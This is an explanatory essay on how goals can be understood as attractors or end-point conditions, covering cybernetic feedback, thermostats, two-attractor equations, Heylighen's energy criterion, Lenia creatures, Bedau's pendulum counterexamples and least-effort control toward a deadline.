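# Goals as attractors and boundary conditions: how a future state can shape present action

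## How can a state that does not exist yet shape what a system does now?

In everyday speech, a goal is something a person wants. Researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), biology, cognitive science and dynamical systems theory use the word more broadly. For many of them, it means roughly an end state that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance, whether or not the system wants anything. In this sense, a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, a salamander regrowing a leg and a torpedo homing in on a ship all have goals.

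Philosophers call an explanation teleological, from the Greek *telos*, or end, when it accounts for something by what comes of it. Such explanations seem to reverse the order of causation, because a cause comes before its effect, while a goal is reached, if at all, only at the end. *Goal-directedness*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on the Principia Cybernetica Web, says that to a Newtonian scientist the idea that a future state could influence the present seems unscientific, even mystical. Garson's *Function and Teleology* uses the common name for this difficulty, the problem of backwards causation, and illustrates it with the kidney. A kidney must already be in the body before it can filter blood, so it is unclear how filtering blood can explain why the kidney is there.

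The question is easy to answer for people. Someone who exercises for her health is moved by the idea of health she has now, along with her present beliefs and desires. Aquinas, as Garson recounts, extended this answer to nature by arguing that God directs mindless things to their ends as an archer aims an arrow at its mark. Without God, the answer is hard to extend to things that have no mind. Ernest Nagel objected in 1977, as Okasha recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), that nothing inside a tadpole much resembles a desire to be a frog. A general solution would have to work for mindless things too.

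### The answer from cybernetics

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a short essay that became one of the founding texts of cybernetics.

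In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, which they defined as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event.

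A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes this test, but many machines fail it. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no particular final condition to reach.

A system can pursue a goal through negative feedback. Feedback means that some of a system's output returns to it as input. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the original one and corrects nothing. In negative feedback, the margin of error, which is the distance between the object and its goal, controls what the object does next. For example, a sound-guided torpedo steers by the noise of a ship. If the ship turns, the sound changes and the torpedo turns too. The torpedo responds to sound in the present, and the future collision does none of the steering. The biologist Daniel McShea generalises the point in Duke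 University's *Teleology*, arguing that the field of sound around the torpedo directs it, so what looks like influence from the future comes from the space around the torpedo.

A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues treated this kind of prediction as a refinement of the same scheme. The cat extrapolates from the mouse's present path, and the extrapolation exists before the two meet. If the mouse doubles back, they never meet, and the cat has run to the wrong spot.

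Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how feedback can go wrong. A light-seeking machine that overshoots its target gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and eventually misses the target altogether in growing swings. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient sits quietly, but when asked to bring a glass of water to his mouth, he swings his hand more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that controlling this kind of feedback might be the main function of the cerebellum.

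The essay settled less than its reputation suggests, at least in its own terms. Rosenblueth and colleagues placed causality outside its scope. They thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it as a cause that comes after its effect, and they proposed to study purpose without that idea. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, which is fully compatible with determinism. Later writers made the stronger claim that feedback shows how an end can act on a beginning. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* credits cybernetics with the notion of "circular causality", in which the effect of a process feeds back into its cause. But the loop is a circle only in the diagram, because each trip round it takes time. The error at noon changes the steering just after noon, and the new steering changes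 the error a moment later, so each cause still comes before its effect.

The definition of purposeful behaviour is less precise than the engineering, and Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that its phrase "may be interpreted" was vague. They also held that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback, yet their table includes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which ends before the frog can use sight to correct it. The two claims are consistent only if a signal received before the strike is enough to meet the feedback requirement.

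### A warm room and a cup of coffee

A room is at 17 degrees Celsius with its thermostat set to 20, and a cup of hot coffee is on the table. Some hours later, the room and the coffee are both at about 20 degrees. Both have converged on an end state, yet most people would say that only the room's heating system has a goal.

The coffee is the simpler of the two. Its state space, the set of all states it can be in, can be treated here as a line of temperatures, and its cooling is a path, or trajectory, along that line. Room temperature is an attractor, a state that the system moves toward from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Hot coffee cools to it, and iced coffee warms to it. All the starting states that lead to a given attractor make up its basin of attraction. Heylighen's *Attractors*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, compares basins to the land drained by rivers,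 where a raindrop ends up in one lake or another depending on which side of a ridge it falls. The coffee has only one basin. A splash of cold milk is a perturbation, a disturbance that moves the system off its path, but the coffee still ends up at room temperature.

If C is the temperature of the coffee and R that of the room, Newton's law of cooling describes the whole process:

dC/dt = −k(C − R)

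Here k is a positive number that depends on the cup. While the coffee is hotter than the room, the right-hand side is negative and the coffee cools. The closer its temperature gets to R, the more slowly it changes.

The heating system has an extra part. A thermostat holds a set point, a stored reference value, and compares the measured temperature with it. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that the heater works in proportion to the error. With T for the temperature of the room, O for the temperature outside and S for the set point,

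dT/dt = −a(T − O) + b(S − T)

Here a measures how fast the house loses heat, and b how strongly the heater responds. The first term is the same as in the coffee equation: with no heating, the room drifts to the temperature outside. The second term is the negative feedback. The room settles where the two balance, at (aO + bS)/(a + b). If it is 5 degrees outside, S is 20 degrees and b is a hundred times a, the room settles at 19.85 degrees. If the weather turns ten degrees colder, the room settles at 19.75, whereas coffee in a room that became ten degrees colder would end up ten degrees colder too.

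The right-hand side of each equation contains only present values, so neither equation includes a future temperature. The 20 in the room's equation is the thermostat's current setting. It is easy to confuse with the 20 degrees that the air will reach later, because the numbers are the same. If the gas is cut off, the thermostat still keeps the valve open even though the air never reaches 20 degrees, so that future temperature cannot be what opened the valve.

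The end state seems to explain so much because the outcome hardly depends on the starting state. The room may begin at 12 degrees or at 17, and somebody may open a window while it warms, but an observer who knows the set point can still forecast the final temperature.

Household thermostats are cruder than the equation. The engineering textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a furnace that is either on or off. When the setting goes from 55 to 65 degrees Fahrenheit at six in the morning, the room warms until it slightly exceeds 65, the furnace shuts down, the room cools to slightly below 65, and the furnace starts again. The attractor is a small cycle around the set point. To keep the room in that cycle, the furnace has to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. A fire that melts the thermostat would take the room out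 of the basin permanently.

The same chapter quantifies the effect of feedback with an example. A car with its throttle fixed to give 65 miles an hour on a level road slows to 60 on a hill with a 1 per cent grade. If a controller adjusts the throttle by comparing the speedometer with the desired speed, the hill slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile an hour. The controlled car runs slightly slower on the flat, at 64.4 miles an hour instead of 65. A more serious danger is that the loop can become unstable if the designer makes the response too strong, as when a public-address system squeals.

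Constraints and boundary conditions can shape a system's path without driving it. A constraint reduces the ways a system can change, as a closed window prevents a draught without supplying heat. A boundary condition comes from outside the equations of motion. The cooling equation, for instance, does not determine how hot the coffee was when someone poured it, so anyone calculating its path has to supply that temperature. A boundary condition usually fixes the start of a path, but it can also fix the end. Requiring a room to be exactly 20 degrees at seven o'clock, for example, limits the possible heating schedules to those that bring it to that temperature at that time.

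The biologist Ernst Mayr, in *Changing ideologies*, a talk recorded in 1997, called processes like the coffee's "teleomatic". His example was a red-hot piece of iron in a room, which eventually reaches room temperature. This is an end point, but universal laws alone bring it about. He kept "teleonomic" for processes directed to a goal that an organism's genetic programme encodes. On that wording, the thermostat fits neither group. Heylighen and Joslyn instead distinguish the cases by whether the system must do work to hold a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium.

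### Attractors, constraints, shapes and rewards

The simplest definition that doesn't mention reward describes a goal as an attractor, the state or set of acceptable states to which the system returns. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of human body temperature, which has a tolerable range of about 35 to 40°C.

A goal can also be a constraint or a boundary condition. On this view, it limits which paths the system can take rather than pulling the system anywhere, just as a fixed arrival time limits a traveller's choice of routes.

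In developmental biology, the corresponding idea is the target morphology, the body shape at which growth and repair stop. A salamander that loses a leg grows new tissue and stops when the leg is complete.

Treating a goal as a reward is different from treating it as a target state. In the standard agent model, an agent chooses actions to maximise expected reward or utility, and nothing in that definition requires a particular end state or stopping point. A thermostat, by contrast, does not maximise temperature, and by its measure a room at 30 degrees is no better than a room at 10. The distinction is not sharp, though. In the most general case described by Principia Cybernetica Web, a goal can be a "fitness" function that ranks every state against every other, and control becomes continuing optimisation.

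### From goals to functions, and back

Goals were prominent in philosophical work on teleology from the 1940s to the early 1970s, after which philosophers of biology turned mostly to functions. The two notions overlap but differ. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A behaviour may also have a function that differs from its goal. Plankton that move up and down through the day respond mainly to light, so the goal may be constant light, but natural selection probably favoured the behaviour for an accompanying benefit, such as avoiding predators.

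Functions offered a tidier way to avoid backwards causation. On what philosophers call the etiological view, the function of the heart is to pump blood because pumping by the hearts of earlier animals helps explain why hearts exist today. The cause is in the past, and natural selection is the mechanism.

Garson attributes the decline of goals partly to this interest in evolution and partly to faults in the theories themselves. One fault was vacuousness, because if a goal is whatever end state a system reaches from different starts and by different routes, then a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has one. Another was that theories relying on signals from the goal could not easily explain how a salmon can have the goal of reaching a stream that has dried up. A thermostat does not raise this problem, because its set point remains even when the gas supply fails. Okasha adds two more mundane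 reasons: cybernetics lost prominence, and biologists talk about functions every day but seldom about goals.

Goals have since come back, largely through biology. McShea and his co-workers have published on the subject steadily since 2012. The biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that engineers had long had a practical science of mechanisms with goals, and suggested that biologists "catch up." *Mind Everywhere* goes further. It argues that experiments on how cells coordinate their growth through bioelectric networks show the need for terms such as intelligence and cognition, because approaches that downplay goals give too little help in controlling what the cells build.

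Others are more guarded. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) accept that an explanation by goals can be shorter than a step-by-step account and can suggest hypotheses worth testing, but warn that it may leave out critical details. Okasha doubts that the examples belong together because, he notes, learning how a salmon finds its stream teaches a biologist nothing about how a tadpole becomes a frog.

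## When does an attractor count as a goal?

A salmon's search for its stream and a tadpole's growth into a frog share no mechanism, but they look alike in state space because each reaches the same end state from many starting points. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen uses this similarity to define a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system, meaning an attractor where the system can remain only while energy or matter keeps flowing through it. The definition does not require a designer, a conscious intention or a cause that comes after its effect.

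### Five signs of a goal

Earlier writers tried to identify goal-directed systems by their outward behaviour. Heylighen reviews five of the signs they used (equifinality, plasticity, persistence, concerted action and negative feedback) and argues that an attractor explains all five.

Equifinality means that many different starting states lead to the same end state, which is true by definition in any basin of attraction. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes plasticity and persistence as the two traditional signs of goal-directed behaviour. For Nagel, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to events that threaten to keep it from the goal. Behaviour in a basin of attraction is plastic because different starting states give different paths to the same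 attractor. It is also persistent, because a perturbed system will still reach the attractor, though this is guaranteed only if the perturbation leaves it inside the basin.

Concerted action means that several parts of a system contribute to one result, as when a cold person shivers while the blood vessels in his skin narrow. The state of his body can be represented as a point with a coordinate for every variable. If that point approaches an attractor, all the coordinates approach their final values, though some may get there sooner.

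Negative feedback takes a line of algebra. If a system with one variable is a small distance d from an attractor, then in the ordinary case

dd/dt ≈ −c × d

where c is a positive number. But this is the coffee's cooling equation, with c in place of k, and the coffee has no sensor and receives no signal from its target. "Negative feedback" here is only the minus sign in an equation, which is much less than a torpedo's steering gear.

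None of these derivations depends on the system being far from equilibrium. They apply to any attractor, so if the energy condition is needed, it is needed for something other than these results.

The five signs also concern what a system would do in situations that may never arise. Philosophers sometimes separate explicit goal-directedness, which requires a representation of the goal state, from implicit goal-directedness, which depends only on causes and dynamics. The implicit kind consists in dynamical convergence, meaning that the behaviour reaches the same result across a range of starting conditions and disturbances. A single observation cannot reveal this. For example, a chicken pecks at a grain and hits it, and so does a mechanical chicken that always pecks at that spot. The difference shows only when somebody moves the grain and the mechanical chicken misses it.

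### A system with two attractors

The coffee had only one basin. The simplest equation with two is

dx/dt = x − x³

The right-hand side is 0.375 at x = 0.5, so x rises, and −1.875 at x = 1.5, so x falls. From any positive starting value, x approaches +1, and by symmetry it approaches −1 from any negative one. At x = 0 the rate is zero, but any small displacement grows, so 0 is the boundary between the two basins.

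Suppose the system is at +1 and a push takes it to 0.1. The rate there is positive (0.099), so x climbs back to +1, which fully corrects the push. A slightly harder push, to −0.1, makes the rate negative (−0.099), so x settles at −1 and the system does nothing to correct the push.

Corrections also take longer near the boundary. The system needs about 1.3 units of time to get back to 0.9 from 0.5, about 3.0 from 0.1, and about 5.3 from 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in distance from the boundary adds about 2.3 units, so the correction time has no upper limit.

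Now add a constant bias, a:

dx/dt = x − x³ + a

A negative bias pushes the system toward lower values of x. At a = −0.3, the upper attractor has moved from 1 to about 0.79 and the boundary from 0 to about 0.34. The push to 0.1, which the system corrected before, now sends it to the lower attractor. The upper attractor exists only while x − x³ can offset the bias at some positive x. For positive x, x − x³ peaks at 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, when x is about 0.577. The attractor and the boundary therefore meet there when a reaches about −0.385, and both disappear if a falls further. At a = −0.4, every starting state leads to about −1.16. A positive bias removes the lower attractor in the same way.

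So a system can lose its goal without any push on x. It also doesn't recover the goal when the bias a returns to 0, because a system at −1.16 is then in the lower basin and moves to −1.

The equation can apply whether or not the system is far from equilibrium. It could describe a ball rolling through thick syrup in a bowl with two hollows, or a cell that burns fuel to hold a gene's activity either above or below some middle level. Heylighen's definition would treat the two cases differently because their physics differs.

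### Reaching a goal and keeping it

*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield, 2012) gives a more abstract version of the idea. It divides the state space into cells, each of which groups many detailed states, and lets time run in steps. At each step n, a goal-function C*ₙ takes the history Hₙ of the system and its environment and returns one cell, which is the system's goal at that step. The goal can therefore change with experience. Butterfield designed the model this way because he was trying to represent George Ellis's proposal about feedback systems that adapt their own goals.

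He then imposes two conditions. First, once a system enters its goal, it stays there forever. Second, if the system is in its goal at step m, the goal-function assigns the same goal at every later step p, so C*ₚ(Hₚ) = C*ₘ(Hₘ). He writes that together these conditions encode the idea that a goal-state is an attractor.

A system that has not reached its goal jumps between cells at random. If there are ten cells, all equally likely, and the goal does not change, the system has a one in ten chance of hitting it at each step. On average it arrives after ten steps, and the chance that it has not arrived after fifty is about half of one per cent. Practically every system therefore reaches its goal without steering towards it. Butterfield concedes that this should not be called "control", "feedback" or "learning", but adds that the same framework could hold rules that reduce the difference between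 the present state and the goal.

His conditions are stricter than the usual idea of an attractor because they do not allow the system to leave once it has arrived, while an ordinary attractor allows small departures. They are also weaker, because they include no disturbances and so cannot explain how a system returns after one. A model like this describes arriving and staying, but not persistence despite disturbances, which most writers took as the main evidence of a goal.

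### The ball in the bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, and it rolls back if someone flicks it. Hardly anybody thinks this persistence means the marble has a goal. Heylighen remarks that the ball's return does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". The energy condition excludes the marble because its energy is as low as it can get at the bottom and it needs no supply to stay there, whereas a heated house in winter needs fuel. The condition separates the marble and the coffee from the house and the human body, roughly as most people would.

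If every attractor of a far-from-equilibrium system counts as a goal, some odd cases qualify. When a pan of liquid is hot enough at the bottom, the liquid begins to circulate in regular loops called convection cells. These are far from equilibrium because they last only while heat flows through the pan, and the liquid settles into them by itself. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research group CLEA in Brussels, classes convection cells as fragile because a small fall in the temperature difference may be enough to destroy them. It therefore denies that they are effectively goal-directed. To qualify, a system must be resilient, meaning that it has to act to maintain itself and succeeds both with and without disturbances.

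CLEA studies resilience in computer models of reaction networks. It calls a network an "organization" if it produces no new kinds of ingredient and replaces everything it uses up. The researchers let organizations form, add or remove ingredients and reactions, and record whether each organization survives, collapses or turns into another. Organizations with larger basins of attraction proved more resilient. But CLEA does not yet know how large a basin has to be for an attractor to count as a goal, and without a figure the difference between a convection cell and a goal-directed system is a matter of degree.

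The group's idea of survival is also somewhat at odds with Heylighen's definition. CLEA allows a resilient organization to survive a disturbance by evolving into a new organization with a different structure. In the two-attractor example, that would be like counting the move from +1 to −1 as a success. Heylighen's definition covers correction only inside a single basin, so a system that leaves the basin and survives has lost its goal, unless its goal was only to survive in some form.

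### Patterns with no energy variable

Lenia is a computer simulation in which the energy condition is hard even to apply. Its world is a grid whose opposite edges join up, and each cell of the grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step the program takes a weighted average of the cells around each cell, feeds it into a fixed growth function G, and updates the cell:

new value = old value + Δt × G(weighted average)

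Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. With certain rules and starting patterns, a compact shape forms and glides across the grid intact. Researchers call these shapes creatures.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) put blind regions in the way of four Lenia creatures. The program leaves the cells of a blind region out of the average and gives the remaining cells correspondingly more weight. Each creature ran for 2,000 steps from the centre of each of ten layouts, starting in each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions, although the program contains no rule for doing so. One began to turn before it touched the region, another often skirted the edge, and the third sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape and set off in the opposite direction. The fourth died on contact, meaning that its pattern faded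 out.

To find the cause, Cool and colleagues placed a small blind patch, three cells by three, on each part of each creature's body in turn. They counted a creature as recovered when the spread of its cell values returned to the range of undisturbed copies. When a patch could kill a creature at some positions, the creature usually survived patches at neighboring positions but left on a new heading. Creatures made large turns only when they recovered slowly and their shape was badly distorted along the way. In the two-attractor equation, recovery is slow near the boundary, and Cool and colleagues infer that these creatures passed close to the edge of their basin before recovering. They could not check this directly because the edge is too hard to compute.

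The attractor here is a family of states with the same shape at any position and heading. After a disturbance, the creature recovers its shape but not necessarily its heading, which Cool and colleagues call partial equifinality. This freedom to change heading makes the detour possible, because a creature that always returned to its old heading would run into the blind region again. The creature that died had the same freedom, but disturbances rarely turned it far, and its front was so fragile that most of them killed it. In the other three, the turn led away from the danger, though Cool and colleagues point out that it might not have.

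Cool and colleagues suggest that the goal of a Lenia creature may be to persist as a recognisable pattern. Heylighen's definition rules this out, because Lenia has no overt energy variable and so cannot be far from equilibrium in the physical sense. Cool and colleagues object that this restriction excludes a system that meets many of the classic criteria, and might exclude any system whose use of energy is unusual or hidden. They would rather rank the marble, the Lenia creature and the human being on one scale by the complexity of their attractors and basins. They leave open whether anyone can build a general measure from that geometry.

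The study counts against the energy condition only if Lenia creatures have goals, and Heylighen could reply that, like the marble, they have none. Dropping the condition also creates a problem. Cool and colleagues describe a fatal disturbance as sending the system to a different attractor, a blank grid. If any attractor can be a goal, the blank grid is as good a candidate as the creature.

### Failure, death and finished goals

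Barandiaran and Rama raise the same difficulty about living things in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. If every end state is an attractor and every attractor is a goal, a system cannot fail, because whatever state it ends in was its goal. An animal that starved would have achieved its goal, and in the most extreme version, the primary goal of a living agent would be to die.

The two-attractor equation has the same gap. After the push to −0.1, the system ends at −1. The equation is symmetrical and provides no basis for ranking either state above the other, so this outcome is a failure only to an observer who has already decided that +1 was the goal.

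Heylighen's energy condition rules out death as a goal, because a corpse drifts toward equilibrium with its surroundings and a goal must be a far-from-equilibrium attractor. But a faulty thermostat that holds a bedroom at 30 degrees still passes every test so far. It burns fuel to maintain that temperature and will restore it after somebody opens a window. Bedau had also noticed that a malfunctioning system would count as directed to the wrong goal, because it is plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state.

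Barandiaran and Rama also object that goals can be satisfied. A thirsty person drinks and then does something else. Butterfield's conditions don't allow for this, because they require a goal, once reached, to remain the goal forever. Every system would have to behave like a marble that stays at the bottom of a bowl once it gets there.

Dynamical systems theory has some ways round this, and Barandiaran and Rama point to transient attractors. One sort occurs along a heteroclinic orbit, a path that runs from one unstable state to the next. Each of these states is a saddle, which draws paths in along some directions and lets them out along others. Suppose the distance along the outward direction grows at a rate equal to its own size. A system that comes in with an outward distance of 0.001 then takes about 6.9 units of time to get 1 unit away. For most of that time it seems to have settled, and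 then it leaves for the next saddle. In another sort, chaotic itinerancy, the system wanders irregularly and lingers in one region after another. Barandiaran and Rama mention these possibilities but don't work out the mathematics. However, a saddle is not an attractor in the ordinary sense. A small disturbance in the outward direction sends the system away sooner, so a goal of this kind is protected against only some disturbances.

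Their other reply is that success changes the landscape. They picture a ball on an elastic blanket, where the ball's own weight alters the slopes it rolls down. An agent that reaches its goal likewise changes the conditions under which it acts next, and the old attractor disappears. The equation with a bias can do this if the bias is allowed to change:

da/dt = −εx

where ε is a small positive number. Let x near +1 stand for drinking, x near −1 for doing anything else, and a for thirst. While the animal drinks, a falls. When it passes −0.385 the drinking attractor vanishes and x drops to the other side. There a slowly rises again, until at +0.385 the other attractor vanishes and the animal goes back to the water.

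This answers the objection, since drinking removes the drinking attractor. But when x and a are both treated as variables, the model has only one attractor, which is the entire cycle of drinking and not drinking. Drinking is an attractor only if we treat thirst as fixed, which is often reasonable because thirst changes slowly. So what counts as a system's goal depends partly on the timescale we consider.

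A goal can also outlast any chance of reaching it, as with the salmon whose stream has dried up. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a musician who trains for a concert hall that no longer exists. No path can end in a state that cannot occur, so a performance in a demolished hall is not an attractor in the mathematical sense. But the slope remains, because the musician's practice still has a direction. Barandiaran and Rama therefore locate the goal in the whole field of tensions that shapes behaviour, and their theory connects that field to how an organism keeps itself going.

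### Bedau's pendulums

Perhaps the marble is too simple to have a goal. Nagel thought something like this, and he added the requirement that independent variables govern a goal-directed system, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau tests the idea on a series of increasingly contrived pendulums.

A system can return to the same state after a disturbance without having a goal. An ordinary pendulum does this when it comes to rest after a gust of wind. It still has no goal if two independent variables affect its motion, as when the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, or the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon, so that gravity varies with altitude. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't solve the problem, because a steel bob above a magnet has those. Requiring the forces to work in coordination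 would exclude the magnet, but it would also exclude a standard biological example of a goal-directed system, the one that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but each responds only to the concentration in the blood, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones is no better, because the two balance in any working goal-directed system, so the condition excludes nearly all the genuine cases. Nagel's later version allowed for this balance but required it to come from the way the system is put together and not just from the laws of nature. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. If you unhitch it, the spread of the arms no longer depends on how fast the engine runs. Bedau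 answers that the same is true of the marble, because it no longer rolls back if you smash the bowl.

The last suggestion is that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. As a counterexample, Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another inside a gravity-free chamber, powering the electromagnet from a distant waterfall, and making the length of the rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are now very indirect, but the device is still a pendulum and still has no goal.

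Bedau's contraption seems to meet Heylighen's energy condition, though Bedau did not design it as a test of that condition. The chamber has no gravity, so the restoring force comes from the magnet, which works only while the generator runs. If so, needing a supply of energy is not enough to make an attractor a goal, and Heylighen has to rely on resilience instead.

The argument depends on the reader agreeing at every step that the new pendulum is "surely" no more goal-directed than the last. Cool and colleagues would not object to placing the marble very low on their scale. Bedau answers anyone who accepts all such systems as goal-directed with Nagel's point that a term that applies to nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything. This is a good argument against a yes-or-no definition but a weaker one against a scale, which can still place the woodpecker far above the marble.

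### Does a goal have to be good for something?

Bedau argues that the pendulum is not goal-directed because its behaviour is of no value to anything. He supports this by considering the same marble and bowl in different surroundings. An animal might have a marble-and-bowl organ that gives it a sense of balance, or people might put a marble in a bowl to find out whether a surface is stable. The marble moves as it did before, but its movement now benefits the animal or the people, and it has become part of a goal-directed system.

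One could reply that the larger system has changed, and that the animal's dynamics supply the goal. Bedau anticipates this reply, arguing that a marble-like system could also be part of a complicated solar system, and that neither the part nor the whole has to have a goal. His example shows that complexity is not enough for a goal. But a defender of Heylighen's view can still say that the animal, unlike the solar system, is resilient and keeps itself far from equilibrium.

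The whirlpool in a draining bath is a harder case for that defender. Like a plant, it needs a continual flow of water to exist. Bedau holds that water is good for the plant but not for the whirlpool, because only the plant has interests. He means that the plant can be better or worse off, whatever anyone thinks of it, and that water promotes its interests. He does not mean that the plant takes an interest in water or that its good is a moral matter. He admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would require a theory of value, which he does not offer.

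The proposal has a clear advantage over attractors alone because it ranks end states. Starvation is a failure, however stable the result, because it is bad for the animal, and a bedroom at 30 degrees is a failure because it is bad for the person trying to sleep there. The proposal has more trouble with goals that do no good. A smoker searching his pockets for a cigarette is as goal-directed as a woodpecker searching for grubs, but the cigarette is bad for him. Bedau could say that this kind of searching is usually beneficial, or that relief from a craving is a benefit of a sort. The first answer places the value in the general ability to search rather than in the particular goal. On the second, "good" comes close to meaning "whatever the system seeks", and then it cannot explain what seeking something is.

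Bedau grants that his suggestion may mean giving up on a purely descriptive theory of goals. Tugby (2024) considers another way of giving up on reduction. He compares goal-directedness to dispositions, such as the fragility of a vase, and finds that attempts to reduce either one run into very similar difficulties. A vase packed in foam is still fragile even though it would survive a fall, so being fragile can't simply mean that the vase would break if dropped. Similarly, a goal-directed animal may never reach its goal because something always gets in the way. Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a certain kind of disposition, or power, and argues for treating it as real without trying to reduce it. If he is right, we can't determine whether a Lenia creature has a goal from basins and energy flows alone.

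## How can a goal work as a condition on the end of a process?

Many goals must be met at a particular time. A traveller needs to be on the platform when the train leaves, and arriving ten minutes later is no use to her. One way to describe such a goal is to state where a process must be at a given time and then ask which paths meet that condition. This differs from an attractor like the coffee's, because the coffee gets close to room temperature eventually but its equation doesn't set a deadline.

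### Fixing the start and fixing the end

If someone throws a ball straight up at v metres per second, its height above the hand after t seconds is vt − 4.9t², ignoring air resistance. The usual calculation starts with the speed of the throw. At 9.8 metres per second, the ball is back in the hand after 2 seconds. We can also start with where the ball must be at both ends and calculate the speed. If it must be in the hand at 0 seconds and again at 2 seconds, then 2v − 19.6 = 0, so v is 9.8. Mathematicians call the first calculation an initial value problem and the second a boundary value problem. Both give the same path, and the catch does not cause the throw in either.

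The end condition can determine the speed of the throw because the starting height does not fix it. The coffee's temperature at nine o'clock, however, fixes its temperature at ten, so anyone who wants it at 50 degrees at ten has to pour it at the right temperature. To meet conditions at both ends, a system needs some freedom in between, which could come from a heater with a variable output, a set of muscles, or chance.

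### A random walk that has to arrive

Chance is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a particle starts at 0 and moves 0.1 to the right or left on the toss of a fair coin, 100 times per unit of time. After 10 units of time, it has made 1,000 moves. Its average final position is 0, and it ends at exactly 10 only about once in 6,000 runs.

If we keep only the walks that end at 10, each has 550 moves to the right and 450 to the left. All orders of these moves are equally likely, because a fair coin produces every sequence of 1,000 tosses with the same probability. The first move therefore goes right with probability 0.55. The average move is 0.01 to the right, which gives a speed of 1 at a hundred moves per unit of time.

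Suppose one of these walks has reached only 5 at time 8. It has 200 moves left to cover a distance of 5, so 125 of them must go right and 75 left. The probability that the next move goes right is now 0.625, and the average speed is 2.5.

If b is the required end point, T the time of arrival, x the present position and t the present time, then

average rate of change of x = (b − x)/(T − t)

This average rate, called the drift, is the distance left divided by the time left. The formula does not include the size of the random moves, and it still holds as the moves become ever smaller and more frequent. In that limit, the process is called a Brownian bridge.

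Every coin was fair, so the particles' drift to the right comes from discarding the other walks. But a machine could produce the same paths with the same frequencies, without discarding any, by recalculating the probabilities before each move and tossing a biased coin. Nobody could tell from a record of the paths which method had produced them.

An intervention could distinguish a particle steered by a machine from one moved by a fair coin. If somebody pushes the particle from 5 back to 3 at time 8, the machine raises the drift to 3.5 and the particle still arrives. With the coin, the particle stays around 3 on average and almost certainly misses. An end condition can therefore describe either how somebody selected the data or how a system works, and only the second resembles a goal.

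### The same rule from least effort

The rule also has a derivation without chance. Let a controller choose the speed u directly:

dx/dt = u

Measure effort by adding up u² over time. To get from x to b in the time left, the controller must average a speed of (b − x)/(T − t), however it divides up the journey. For a given average, the sum of the squares is smallest when the speed never varies. The least-effort choice is therefore

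u = (b − x)/(T − t)

which is the drift of the conditioned walk. With b = 10 and T = 10, a steady speed of 1 from the start costs 10 units of effort, while waiting until time 5 and then moving at 2 costs 20. A system that finds itself at 5 when the time is 8 should move at 2.5.

The future appears in this rule only as two numbers, b and T. The controller already has both at time t, just as the thermostat already has its set point, so nothing in the future has to affect the present.

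The rule corrects a given gap more strongly as the deadline approaches, whereas a system near an attractor closes the gap at a constant proportional rate. Under the rule, that rate is 1/(T − t), so with a deadline of T = 10 it rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.5 at time 8 and 10 at time 9.9. If random disturbances continue to the end, arriving exactly at the goal takes unlimited effort on average.

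A controller can avoid this by letting the system finish near b instead of exactly at it. If each unit of squared error at the end counts as much as w units of effort, the best speed becomes (b − x)/(T − t + 1/w). With w = 1, the system at 5 moves at about 1.67 instead of 2.5, and if nothing disturbs it, it finishes at about 8.33. Neither rule applies after T, so neither keeps the system at b.

### Intentions as constraints on movement

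Robert Shaw, Peter Kugler and Jeffrey Kinsella-Shaw built a theory of behaviour, called intentional dynamics, around conditions of this kind. They worked in ecological psychology, a school that explains perception and action by the relation between an animal and its surroundings. According to CESPA's *Intentional Dynamics*, a summary from Shaw's research centre at the University of Connecticut, a system can fulfil an intention only if the intention acts as a global constraint on its local actions. For example, the position of a target constrains how a person combines the movements of a throw, and the facial profile that an orthodontist wants constrains the treatment plan.

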